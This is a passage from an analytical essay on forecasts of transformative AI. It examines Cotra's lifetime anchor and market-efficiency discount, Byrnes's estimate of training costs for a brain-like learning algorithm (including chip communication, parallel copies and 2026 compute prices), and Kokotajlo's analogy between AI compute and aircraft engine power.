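Having built the distribution, Cotra gave her reasons for doubting the hypothesis behind it. One is that it breaks with the scaling trends. Suppose that a transformative model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and has 10^15 parameters. With 10^27 FLOP for training, it gets this much experience:

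10^27 FLOP ÷ 10^16 FLOP per subjective second = 10^11 subjective seconds

The budget allows a hundred lifetimes of experience, about as much as GPT-3 had. But this model would have 10^15 parameters to set from that experience, nearly 6,000 times GPT-3's 175 billion. In a worked example elsewhere in Part 3, Cotra calculates the number of data points needed as 1,700 times the parameter count to the power of 0.8, which comes to 1.7 × 10^15 for this model. Even with a horizon of one second per data point, the model would need 17,000 times more experience than the budget allows.

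A much smaller model would avoid this. By the same formula, a model with 10^12 parameters, running on 10^12 FLOP per subjective second and learning from one-second data points, would take about 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well within the anchor's range. But it would have to do transformative work with a thousandth of the brain's computation. Cotra thought this quite unlikely, because 2020 architectures would have to be far more efficient than the brain's, and she saw no reason to expect that from other technologies. She also thought it somewhat unlikely that such short horizons would be enough.

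Alternatively, researchers could keep the large model and find a way to train it on far less data than the trend predicts. Most people who take the lifetime anchor seriously have something closer to this in mind. In the conversation with Filan, Cotra described it as writing down "the baby's development algorithm" and letting the machine learn the rest quickly. She knew of no plausible way to do it within the two to five years her question allows. Researchers had used stochastic gradient descent, the standard form of gradient descent, for decades without dramatically improving its sample efficiency. The method applies the same kind of small correction after every example, whereas a person can reason about what a new fact implies and revise only the beliefs it affects.

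Some people had told Cotra that a full human curriculum would be different from the tasks researchers had tried, because the model would learn the basics early and eventually develop a better way of learning. She gave their judgement some weight but didn't find the argument convincing.

Cotra did think that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She expected it to acquire this ability through meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model with its own, better procedure for learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar over hundreds of millions of generations, each lasting months or years. If it also takes months or years of experience to tell which of two candidate models learns better, each data point has to cover that much experience, and the estimate rises towards the long-horizon figure of 10^38 FLOP. The efficiency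 of human learning therefore suggests a low compute requirement only if someone can write the learning algorithm by hand, because finding it through training would take a lot of compute.

Meta-learning had produced little by 2020, and Cotra checked whether that counted against her view. She considered a model with 3 billion parameters, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, that learns to master an unfamiliar video game in an hour:

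3,600 seconds × 10^11 FLOP per second × 6.5 × 10^10 data points ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which she called optimistic for 2020, the training would cost about $200 million. Nobody was likely to pay that for a program that learns to play video games, so it was unsurprising that no such program existed.

Filan asked whether psychology could settle the choice between the lifetime and evolution anchors, since it resembles the old dispute over how much of the mind is innate. Cotra had deliberately avoided that literature because she expected it to be a mess. She also doubted that it would answer the question. Even if people learn nearly all of their behaviour, they may inherit an excellent learning algorithm that evolution took a very long time to find.

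Cotra uses the poor sample efficiency of existing models twice, once to raise the anchor's median a thousandfold and once to lower its weight, so one could object that she is double counting.

### If it was so cheap, why had nobody done it?

Cotra argued against the lifetime anchor using the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what people know, so obvious opportunities for large profits shouldn't go unused. Even with the thousandfold allowance, the anchor gives a substantial probability that less compute than AlphaStar's would have been enough to train a transformative model, and a large probability that a training run costing $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. Several companies could have afforded this and would have gained enormously, but none had done it. Investors also didn't price AI companies as if a transformative model were near. The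 anchor also implied that the value machine learning adds to the economy would jump very suddenly from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions.

Cotra turned the argument into numbers by cutting away part of each hypothesis's distribution. She set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to about zero, left everything above 10^27 alone, and let the discount fade out in between on a logarithmic scale. If the share she kept rises evenly with each order of magnitude, it looks like this:

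| Training compute | Cost in 2020 at 10^17 FLOP per dollar | Share of the probability kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $1 million | None |
| 10^24 FLOP | $10 million | A quarter |
| 10^25 FLOP | $100 million | Half |
| 10^26 FLOP | $1 billion | Three quarters |
| 10^27 FLOP | $10 billion | All |

The discount removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. (A symmetrical bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude would lose about 35%, so about 30% is reasonable for a curve with a long right tail.) The short-horizon hypothesis lost about 10%, and the others lost less than 5% each. Removing probability from the low end raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, or 10,000 brain lifetimes, and the forecast used this adjusted version.

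Cotra described the same discount to Filan in dollars. If training a transformative model cost $1 million, somebody would very probably have done it already, but if it cost $30 billion, she could infer nothing from the fact that nobody had. Filan pointed out that a developer who feared a catastrophe might hold back, but Cotra didn't expect the relevant companies to be so altruistic. Her critics, many of whom expected transformative AI within about five years, complained that she overestimated how efficient markets are and was ruling out their view in advance. She conceded that she was sort of ruling it out, though not absolutely.

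The argument has a gap even if markets are efficient. A company with $1 billion in 2019 could have bought 10^26 FLOP, but not a learning algorithm that nobody had invented. The lack of a transformative model is evidence about the algorithms people had, and about those they could have recognised as promising enough to pay for. If the right algorithm was still unknown, there would have been no transformative model in 2020 whether that algorithm needed 10^24 FLOP or 10^34.

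Cotra's question allows for part of this, because it is about the algorithms of 2020. At the end of Part 3 she says the distributions for later years will put more probability on low levels of compute, perhaps even below 10^23 FLOP. The discount still seems somewhat too strong for her question. She gave researchers two to five years to design the training run, and a design that would have taken until 2023 could not have earned anyone money by 2020.

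Byrnes's claim is about how much compute the learning algorithm would use once somebody had it, so it doesn't depend on how hard the algorithm was to find. One could fairly argue that it was hard to find. Companies can spend money on research as well as chips, and they would have hired people to find a powerful algorithm that needed little compute if one had been within easy reach.

A similar argument against the genome anchor has the same gap. If meta-learning needed only as many parameters as the mouse genome has bytes, training a model to pick up new video games would have cost between $2 million and $3 million. Various attempts had failed to produce such a model, which Cotra took as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. But she thought researchers might have to understand how a genome encodes a brain, or invent something equally good, before they could build such a compact model.

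Cotra called the market argument almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, although removing 30% of the probability is a factor of only 1.4. Without that argument, her weight might have been 7% if the factor was 1.4, or 10% if it was two. If she had divided her 90% equally among the six hypotheses, each would have received 15%. Her doubts about sample efficiency therefore lowered the weight at least as much as the market argument did, and more if the factor was 1.4. These doubts are also about the methods of 2020, but they rest on a record of trained models, which is stronger evidence than the inaction of companies.

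### From operations to a date

A requirement in FLOP becomes a date when someone can afford it. For every year, Cotra compared the compute needed with the compute that the biggest spender could buy:

affordable compute = (dollars spent on one training run) × (FLOP per dollar)

The probability for a given year is the share of Cotra's requirements distribution that lies below the amount of computation affordable that year. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected spending on the largest training run to grow quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based that ceiling on megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, levelling off after about six orders of magnitude of improvement. Hardware had improved by twelve orders of magnitude in the previous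 75 years, she told Filan, and she guessed that it would improve by six in the next 80.

The third input is algorithmic progress, which lowers the amount of compute required. Cotra set a separate rate and limit for each hypothesis. For the lifetime anchor, the compute needed halves every 3.5 years and can fall by at most two orders of magnitude, from 10^28 FLOP in 2020 to 10^26 by 2100. For the medium-horizon hypothesis, it halves every two years and can fall by up to three orders of magnitude. For the evolution anchor, it can fall by up to five.

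With her figure of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2025, and ignoring the gradual levelling off, the inputs give:

| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest affordable training run | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 9 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Median requirement under the lifetime anchor | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP |

The two lines cross in about 2028. So on Cotra's assumptions, if the lifetime anchor was right, there was an even chance that a transformative model would be affordable before the end of the decade. Her 5% weight on the anchor kept this result from dominating her near-term forecast.

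Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress for the lifetime anchor than for the other five. She explained to Filan that she allowed less room for improvement in the hypotheses that already needed less compute, because she assumed they were closer to the best possible. She admitted that she had "basically made up" the limits on improvement. The rates had slightly more basis, since she started from the 16-month halving time for image classifiers and lengthened it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later identified that lengthening as the forecast's most damaging error.

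The limit of two orders of magnitude matters for the disagreement with Byrnes because it keeps the anchor's median at or above 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred brain lifetimes, for the rest of the century. A new algorithm that learned as efficiently as a child would need about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra assigns probability to such an algorithm only in the low tail of one lightly weighted hypothesis, no matter how long researchers have to find it.

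Her allowance for breakthroughs hardly changes this. It lowers the probability that none of the six hypotheses provides enough compute from 10% to 3% by 2100, but it does little to reduce the compute that a feasible task needs. If the seven percentage points it frees are divided in proportion to the existing weights, the lifetime anchor gains less than half a point.

With everything combined, Epoch AI reports a probability of about 8% that the compute for a transformative model becomes affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 for transformative AI itself to avoid suggesting too much precision.

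The weight on the lifetime anchor hardly affects that median. Cotra told Filan that when she gave all the hypotheses equal weight, the probability for the next 30 years stayed about the same, but the probabilities for the next five and ten years changed a good deal. Her employer, Open Philanthropy, was most interested in those earlier years. It wanted to know whether transformative AI had a real chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years, since that would justify spending more on AI risk and betting on particular companies and architectures. By the table's figures, the lifetime anchor accounts for roughly three of the eight percentage points before 2030, even though it has only 5% of the weight.

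Spending has a similar effect on the early years. If developers had been willing to spend $100 billion instead of $1 billion on a run at the time of the interview, the probability for the following five years would have risen from 3% to 10%. If spending had doubled every year instead of every two and a half years, the probability by 2036 would have risen from 20% to 25%.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters, who are people with strong records of prediction, forecast hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that their answers differed substantially from Cotra's on all three. They expected much less spending, slower falls in hardware prices and faster algorithmic progress. Using their median answers lowers the model's probability for 2050 from just under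 half to about 20%. The tournament didn't ask how much compute a transformative model would have needed in 2020, so the calculation keeps Cotra's six weights.

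## 2021: Byrnes on the cost of training once the brain's learning algorithm is understood

Cotra's forecast gives little weight to the possibility that someone will work out how the brain learns. Steven Byrnes considered it in September 2021, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor*. He asked how long it would take and how much it would cost to train a transformative model once researchers understood the brain's learning algorithm well enough to write a version of it for computer chips.

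### Four assumptions

Byrnes starts from four assumptions:

1. Human intelligence has a "secret sauce", and it looks like a learning algorithm, together with an inference algorithm (the procedure for using what the learner has learned).
2. This learning algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks. A new network architecture wouldn't count, but something built on inferring probabilistic programs might.
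3. People are capable of understanding the algorithm, but nobody knows yet how it works.
4. Researchers will eventually work it out and get transformative AI from it.

Byrnes writes that he doesn't exactly believe these assumptions, and suggests thinking of them as the outlook of Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who has long argued for building AI on principles taken from the neocortex. He later added that he was also assuming nobody had already reached TAI by an unrelated route.

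From these assumptions he draws two conclusions that he calls plausible, meaning that each has a probability above about 25%. The first is that within ten years of understanding the algorithm, developers would have well-tested, widely used, industrial-scale systems for training models with it all the way to TAI. The second is that training such a model from scratch would cost less than $10 million.

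One commenter objected that the argument depended mainly on its assumptions. The commenter thought knowledge of biology might justify believing that the brain has a special learning algorithm unlike deep learning, but saw no way to justify believing that people could understand it, or that they would find it before some other route to AGI succeeded. Byrnes replied that he was arguing only that the conclusions followed from the assumptions. He added that the time to AGI by any single route is an upper limit on the time to AGI, since another route might be quicker.

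That reply is fair, but a forecast requires multiplying the conditional probability by the probability of the assumptions. If each of the four assumptions is 70% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 24%. Multiplying that by a 25% chance of the low price gives 6%. If each assumption is 90% likely, the result is 16%. Byrnes didn't give probabilities for the assumptions, and his 25% is a minimum.

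The assumption that people can understand the algorithm also affects the cost. Byrnes told another commenter that the opposite case is a learning algorithm like a Rube Goldberg machine, which works through a long chain of odd parts. Developers might still find such an algorithm by automated search, but the search would add to the cost. The algorithm they found might also have little in common with the brain's, which would make it harder to predict how much compute it would need. Cotra had a similar worry about meta-learning.

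### Cotra's two objections

Cotra's main objections to the lifetime anchor were that it broke with scaling trends and that, if it were true, some company could already have trained a transformative model cheaply. Byrnes replies to the first objection that the trends describe deep neural networks. If the brain's algorithm is of a fundamentally different type, there is no reason to expect it to need the same amount of data for a model of a given size. He replies to the second that no company can use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. He adds that Cotra more or less explicitly rejected his assumptions in her report, so "disagree" may not be the right word.

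Setting aside the deep-learning trends removes one reason to expect a high training cost, and Byrnes bases his case for a low one on how people learn. If a machine runs an algorithm like the brain's on data like a person's, it should end up with roughly a person's abilities after roughly a person's amount of experience. This follows only if the "algorithm" includes whatever lets a newborn learn as babies do. If researchers worked out how the cortex changes its synapses but not what makes a baby attend to faces and voices, their machine might learn the wrong things.

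A later commenter suggested that the brain might not break the trend. The commenter estimated that an adult brain can store about 10^15 bits and has taken in about 10^16 bits through the eyes by age 30, ten times its capacity. Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022, could store 2 × 10^12 bits and trained on about 10^13, five times its capacity. If the comparison is sound, Cotra was wrong to think that a lifetime holds too little experience to train a brain-sized model, and Byrnes has less reason to suppose that the brain learns in a fundamentally different way. However, the comparison treats a bit of vision as equal to a bit of text, even though most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before.

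### Counting human inefficiency twice

Byrnes also disputes Cotra's factor of 1,000. He sets aside her reasons that would require a long discussion of neuroscience and replies to two others. One is that existing models need far more data than a person does. He again answers that those models use a different algorithm.

His reply to her comparisons between technology and nature is more interesting. From energy use she had taken a gap of 1 to 3 orders of magnitude for the brain's FLOP/s, and from manufacturing a gap of 3 to 5 for a lifetime's FLOP. But a machine with the brain's sample efficiency needs the same 10^9 seconds of experience as the brain, and the seconds cancel:

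(machine's FLOP/s × 10^9 s) ÷ (brain's FLOP/s × 10^9 s) = machine's FLOP/s ÷ brain's FLOP/s

So Cotra had two estimates of the same ratio for a brain-like algorithm, and their ranges meet at her median of 3 orders of magnitude.

Byrnes then rejects both. Carlsmith's figure is already an estimate of what a computer would need to do the brain's work, so it includes any inefficiency of silicon compared with neurons. The price per FLOP also reflects real machine-learning projects. Multiplying the result by 1,000 because human artefacts are inefficient therefore counts the inefficiency twice.

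He illustrates this with energy. In the original post he assumed that computers perform about 5 billion FLOP per joule:

10^15 FLOP/s ÷ (5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule) = 200,000 watts

That is 200 kilowatts, which is 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts and costs about $20 an hour in electricity. Adding three more orders of magnitude on the grounds that human artefacts are generally worse than natural ones would raise the figure to 200 megawatts, and would plainly be a mistake.

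A commenter pointed out that the figure of 5 billion operations per joule was about a thousand times too low. An NVIDIA A100, a chip for AI work, draws 250 watts and performs more than 10^15 low-precision operations per second at its peak. Byrnes had taken his figure from a list of supercomputers. He guessed that the gap came mostly from the difference between the large blocks of regular arithmetic at which AI chips excel and operations on arbitrary numbers fetched from memory. He agreed that the AI chip was the closer comparison and added a note to the post. At the commenter's rate of about 5 × 10^12 operations per joule, 10^15 operations per second take 200 watts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a stricter figure for the A100, a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit floating-point numbers. At that rate, 10^15 operations per second take a little over three chips and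 about 800 watts.

The correction shrinks the gap between machine and brain from a factor of 10,000 to between 10 and 40 at peak speed, but the argument doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If anything, the corrected example is better, because a factor of 10 to 40 falls within the range that Cotra quoted for the energy use of human artefacts, even without an inefficiency factor.

However, the argument covers only hardware. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, and Cotra was mostly worried about the software. Engineers who have to invent their own learning algorithm may well produce one a thousand times worse than evolution's, and Carlsmith's conversion doesn't allow for that. Byrnes can leave out this possibility because he assumes that engineers have the brain's algorithm. The charge of double counting removes one of the analogies supporting Cotra's forecast for the methods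 of 2020, but it doesn't affect the evidence about data.

### Could a machine need less than the brain?

Byrnes goes further and puts the factor well below 1, at least after people have spent a few years making the algorithm run efficiently. Engineers could use a chip to simulate neurons that carry out the learning algorithm, which gives a factor of 1 by definition, or they could understand the algorithm and program it directly. He expects the direct approach to need much less computation, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds but would take vastly longer to get the answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

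His neural example is a central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm. A simple one might consist of 30 neurons that pass a wave of activity round and round in a loop. If the learning algorithm needs that rhythm, a programmer can replace all 30 with one line of code:

y = sin(ωt + φ)

Here t is the time, ω sets the speed of the rhythm and φ sets its starting point. With Carlsmith's default neuron model, 30 neurons need 390,000 FLOP/s, not counting synapses. If computing a sine takes around 20 FLOP, doing it 1,000 times a second needs 20,000 FLOP/s. The saving is about twentyfold, and larger if the program can compute the sine less often.

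But a circuit like this is about the easiest case one could choose, because its whole output follows from two constants. The saving for the entire brain depends on how much of the brain's computation shrinks in this way. If half of it shrank twentyfold and the rest stayed the same, the factor would be:

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.525

To bring the factor down to 0.1, about 95% of the computation would have to shrink that much.

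Synapses are harder to replace with a formula. Many of their strengths record what a person has learned, such as vocabulary or the way home, and no short equation generates those. Using Carlsmith's lowest figure of one FLOP per spike instead of his middle figure of ten would reduce the compute tenfold, but reducing it further would require fewer synapses or fewer spikes. That may be possible, because neurons are often redundant. In the comments, Byrnes said his best guess would be less than one FLOP per spike after adapting the algorithm to silicon, though he thought it reasonable to defer to Carlsmith in the meantime.

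The calculator comparison also overstates how much compute can still be saved. Simulating each transistor in a calculator corresponds to simulating each ion channel in the brain, and Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s already leaves out nearly everything at that level. Someone who starts from that estimate and then applies the full saving from replacing a simulation with an algorithm counts part of the saving twice.

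Byrnes has another argument that doesn't depend on the pattern generator. Chips perform sequential steps perhaps ten million times faster than neurons. A fast processor can simulate many slow ones in turn, but many slow processors can't match a fast one on a task whose steps must be done in order. Programmers can therefore use methods that evolution couldn't. Given his assumptions, this makes some reduction in compute likely. Carlsmith's estimate of the compute for synapses leaves room for a factor of about 0.1, but Byrnes gives no argument that establishes a much lower value.

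### How long one run would take

A cheap training run could still be slow. Byrnes estimates the time by scaling up from AlphaStar's training run, which used 10^23 FLOP in 14 days. Ten times the computation at the same rate would take 140 days. The model would go through 30 subjective years in that time, which is about 80 times real time.

This assumes that engineers can divide a brain-like algorithm among many chips as easily as they divided AlphaStar, and communication between the chips might prevent that. In 2015, AI Impacts compared supercomputers with the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS) and found that the best machines fell short of matching the brain in real time by less than a factor of ten. If a brain-like algorithm can't run much faster than real time, a 30-year education would take about 30 years.

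Byrnes thinks this is too pessimistic, because the TEPS benchmark sends data between points chosen at random, which in a large machine are nearly always on different chips. Most of the brain's connections are short. Dividing its million cubic millimetres among 400 chips gives each chip a cube 13.5 millimetres on a side, and a connection much shorter than that usually stays within one cube. Two kinds of signal remain. Some travel along the brain's 160,000 kilometres of myelinated fibres, the insulated ones that cover long distances, which he takes to be 5 centimetres long on average. Others travel along short fibres that happen to cross the boundary between two cubes, and the boundaries add up to 0.22 square metres. With each fibre firing 0.1 to 2 times a second, he gets:

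| Signals | Fibres | TEPS |
|---|---|---|
| Long fibres between chips | 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^8 to 6 × 10^9 |
| Short fibres crossing a boundary | 8 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^9 to 1.6 × 10^11 |
| All signals in the brain, according to AI Impacts | | 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 |

The traffic between chips is thus a few thousand times lower than the AI Impacts total. Byrnes attributes the difference both to the short connections and to long fibres that can branch near their ends, so that one message between chips reaches many neurons. He acknowledges that the estimate is rough. An acquaintance who counted the fibres crossing a plane in three small samples of cortex found about 17 times as many per square metre as Byrnes had assumed. Even with that higher density, the traffic between chips is more than a hundred times lower than the AI Impacts total.

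He also argues from general principles that the brain's algorithm must be easy to run in parallel, because the brain runs it on slow neurons. Since chips are ten million times faster than neurons, he reasons, engineers could be 100,000 times worse at dividing up the work and still run a brain at 100 times its natural speed. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because running at that speed would take 10^17 FLOP/s however fast the individual steps are. That is the theoretical peak of a thousand V100s, which would all have to keep exchanging data.

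Memory is a further constraint, which Byrnes mentions only in a footnote. He judges that 400 chips are in the right general range for the neocortex's 10^14 synapses. At one byte per synapse, storing them would take 100 terabytes. Four hundred A100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 32 terabytes, so the estimate was somewhat optimistic in 2021. According to NVIDIA, eight of the newer B300 chips hold 2.1 terabytes in total, so 400 would hold 105 terabytes. Any working memory the learning rule needs would be extra.

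### Building the tools, and the number of full runs

A fundamentally different algorithm would also need its own software, perhaps its own chips, and people trained to use it. Byrnes compares this with deep learning, which took seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2, a model with more than a billion parameters, in 2019. In between came the programming tools TensorFlow in 2015 and PyTorch in 2016, and Google's first specialised chip for neural networks, also in 2016. He expects a successor to need only three to six years, because much would carry over, including data centres, expertise in parallel computing and investors willing to spend millions on training one model.

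One commenter thought even this was long. The commenter and two colleagues had turned a paper describing a new learning algorithm into a fast, working system in less than a year, and had used it to solve a practical problem. But they ran everything on an old laptop, and the finished program ran on a circuit board small enough to wear on the wrist, so the project is weak evidence of how long it takes to make an algorithm run reliably on hundreds of chips.

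Byrnes guesses that developers would need as few as one or two full-length runs, along with many smaller experiments. He believes that OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once and chose its settings by extrapolating from smaller models. Developers might also be able to fix a run that had gone wrong instead of starting again. GPT-3 offers only limited support for his guess, because OpenAI had scaling laws to extrapolate from, while the first people to use a new algorithm would have to discover how it scales.

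He considers it plausible that training would add less than five years. Two runs of 140 days would take about nine months, and adding three to six years for the tools keeps the total well within his ten years. The model may also need less than thirty subjective years, since the best 15-year-old programmers outdo most adults. But if a model could only learn in real time, even a 15-year education alone would exceed the ten years.

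Byrnes says that could also happen if a model can reach AGI only by controlling a physical robot for tens of thousands of hours, handling objects and talking to people. Thirty thousand hours is almost three and a half years without a break, and faster chips would not shorten it. He thinks it highly unlikely that so much time with a robot will be needed. He expects developers to use videos, books and virtual environments, all of which they can speed up, and to add a little real-world practice at the end. As evidence, he notes that people who have lived their whole lives in the real world quickly adapt to virtual reality.

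### Whether copies can pool what they learn

The longest exchange under *Brain-inspired AGI and the lifetime anchor* began with a commenter who thought Byrnes needn't worry about whether one copy of a model could learn at many times human speed, because developers could have thousands of copies learn side by side. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, trained in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at an ordinary pace and a single network learned from all the games.

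Byrnes turned this into a thought experiment about ten copies of a model that resembles an eight-year-old's brain. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. The question is whether anyone could then combine the copies into one model that has learned everything they learned and is no worse than if it had done the ten things one after another.

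Byrnes thought a machine-learning engineer would say that training can be done in parallel, because deep learning does this all the time, while a biologist would say it can't, because brains never evolved to do it. His own view was in between. Some learning must happen in order, since people have to learn multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before the more abstract parts of algebra. But he was cautiously optimistic about parallel training on unrelated subjects with frequent merging.

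The commenter replied that the biologist's answer begs the question. Animals can't split into copies and merge again, whatever algorithm their brains use, so the fact that they never do is no evidence about the algorithm. There are also statistical reasons to expect merging to help. A correction based on one example is noisy, and averaging over many examples makes it more accurate. The commenter cited a 2021 experiment by Geiping and colleagues in which an image classifier needed 3,000 steps when each step used the full training set and 117,000 when each used a small batch.

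Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would be useful, but didn't know whether it would cut 30 serial years to 15, 5 or 2. Another participant observed that the brain seems to learn quickly from one example at a time, and nobody knows how. If its learning rule doesn't average over examples, it might gain less from parallel experience than deep learning does.

The commenter has the stronger argument on the narrower point, since the limits of animals are not evidence about copying software. Averaging the corrections to ten networks works in deep learning because all ten start each step with identical parameters, and developers could keep copies of a brain-like model nearly identical by merging them very often. But some things have to be learned in order, which developers can't change, and nobody has measured the length of the longest such sequence in a human education.

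This dispute concerns time much more than money. Thirty copies that each get one year of experience use as much computation as one copy that gets thirty years. The total rises only if the copies duplicate each other's learning, as they may when batches are very large. Each of the 3,000 steps in the experiment, for example, had to go through the whole training set. The dispute matters most if Byrnes is wrong about communication between chips and a single copy can't run much faster than a person. Developers would then need 30 copies that merge almost perfectly to finish in a year.

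### The price of 10^24 FLOP in 2019 and in 2026

At the 2019 price, $10 million bought 10^24 FLOP, so Byrnes's limit of $10 million allowed a factor of 1 and no more. For 2026 the price follows from a chip's peak speed, its rent, and its utilisation, which is the share of the peak that a training run achieves:

price = 10^24 FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × rent per hour

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives peak 16-bit speeds of 989 trillion FLOP/s for NVIDIA's H100 and 2,250 trillion for the newer B200. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites utilisation of 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining on B300s, which have the same 16-bit peak as the B200, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

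SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the price of renting an H100 as $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. On-demand rental has since become more expensive. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that, from 1 October, the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates to $4.50 for an H100, $8.50 for a B200 and $9.50 for a B300.

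| Chip | Utilisation | Rent per hour | Chip-hours | Price of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, March 2026 | 40% | $2.80 | 700,000 | $2.0 million |
| H100, October 2026 | 40% | $4.50 | 700,000 | $3.2 million |
| B200, October 2026 | 40% | $8.50 | 310,000 | $2.6 million |
| B300, October 2026 | 40% | $9.50 | 310,000 | $2.9 million |
| B300, October 2026 | 21% | $9.50 | 590,000 | $5.6 million |

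Renting a brain's lifetime of computation therefore costs between $2 million and $6 million, two to five times less than in 2019. At the 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar that Cotra assumed for 2025, it would cost $2.5 million, so her forecast of this input has held up well.

The fall would have been steeper if rents had followed the price of the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, the performance a dollar buys in new AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. But demand for computing has pushed rents up. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that customers renewing long rentals of the H100's generation were paying up to twice their original rate, and that B300 rents had risen by more than 60% since the chip came out. A company that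 owns its chips pays less than one that rents them. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025. Over four years of constant use at 40% utilisation, that comes to about $500,000 for 10^24 FLOP, excluding servers, buildings and electricity.

Lower precision would reduce the price further. The B200 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, which would halve the $2.6 million price at the same utilisation, and Carlsmith thought eight bits were probably enough for a simple synapse. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes training with 4-bit numbers, which can do useful work at more than 100% of a chip's 16-bit peak. Matching the 16-bit peak of a GB200, 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, at the B200's rent would bring the price to about $940,000. Chipmakers are putting most of their effort into low-precision arithmetic. NVIDIA's preliminary figures for its Rubin chip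 are 4,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, less than twice the B200's speed, and 17,500 trillion at 8 bits, nearly four times the B200's speed at that precision. A brain-like algorithm that needed 16-bit precision would miss most of that improvement.

All of these utilisation figures come from neural networks that people designed for such chips. A brain-like algorithm with sparse, irregular activity might do much worse. On rented B200s or B300s, 10^24 FLOP costs less than $10 million if utilisation is above about 12%. The brain's speed is a larger uncertainty. At Carlsmith's 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime would cost $200 million to $600 million, and Byrnes would need a factor of about 0.02 to 0.05 to stay under his limit. With Carlsmith's central estimate and Cotra's factor of 1,000, the cost is $2 billion to $6 billion.

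Four hundred B300s at 40% utilisation would finish 10^24 FLOP in 32 days, compared with the 140 days that Byrnes got from AlphaStar. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At the same utilisation, it would finish in 28 minutes. If some lessons have to come before others, no single model could go through a childhood that fast, but judging by FLOP/s alone, the site could run nearly 600,000 brain-sized learners at once in real time.

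## 2021 to 2022: Whether the brain's compute says anything about a machine's

Byrnes's low estimate depends on having the brain's learning algorithm. Eight months before his essay, in January 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo of the Center on Long-Term Risk had defended a version of the lifetime anchor that didn't require that algorithm. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he proposed watching for the moment when developers can afford to train a neural network as big as the human brain for as long as a human lifetime. He left "size" and "training time" vague on purpose, so his milestone isn't tied to exactly 10^24 FLOP.

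### Engines and bird muscle

Kokotajlo compares the debate about AI with an imagined debate about flight in the late 1800s. An optimist says that engines are still too weak for their weight, but expects a flying machine within a few years of engines matching bird muscle in power per kilogram. A sceptic replies that nobody knows how buzzards soar without flapping or how birds steer, and that evolution took billions of generations to produce a bird. The sceptic's facts are correct, but the flying machine arrived when the optimist predicted.

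Before he had any figures, Kokotajlo suspected that the power-to-weight ratio was the key quantity. He then looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, later collected figures for other early engines. On the graph of these figures, the ratio rises over time, and powered flight begins at about the point where engines match birds. The data have gaps because many engines have no published power or weight. Most of the steam-engine points use the weight of a whole locomotive, which understates those engines' ratios.

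He concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but engine power determined the decade in which it was invented. The graph can't establish this, because knowledge of gliding and steering was growing in the same years, and a single invention isn't enough to tell which of several improvements determined the timing. Engineers can also calculate from physics how much power it takes to keep a given wing and load in the air, but no such theory gives the FLOP needed to design a chip or run a company. The case for size and training time as the key quantities in AI therefore depends on trends in neural networks.

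He also argues that more of the key quantity makes design easier. With engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, people who understood little about birds could have flown in a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a small propeller for steering. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with such an engine, but a working design would have been much easier to find. Similarly, developers who can't reach human-level AI with a lifetime's compute can try a larger network and train it for longer.

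### What the brain's complexity shows

Kokotajlo thinks the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that AI is a long way off, though many people take them as signs that it is. He imagines that transformative AI needs only a simple network ten times the size of the brain, trained for ten times as long. That would take a hundred times a lifetime's compute, or about 10^26 FLOP. He asks whether the human brain would look any different if this were true.

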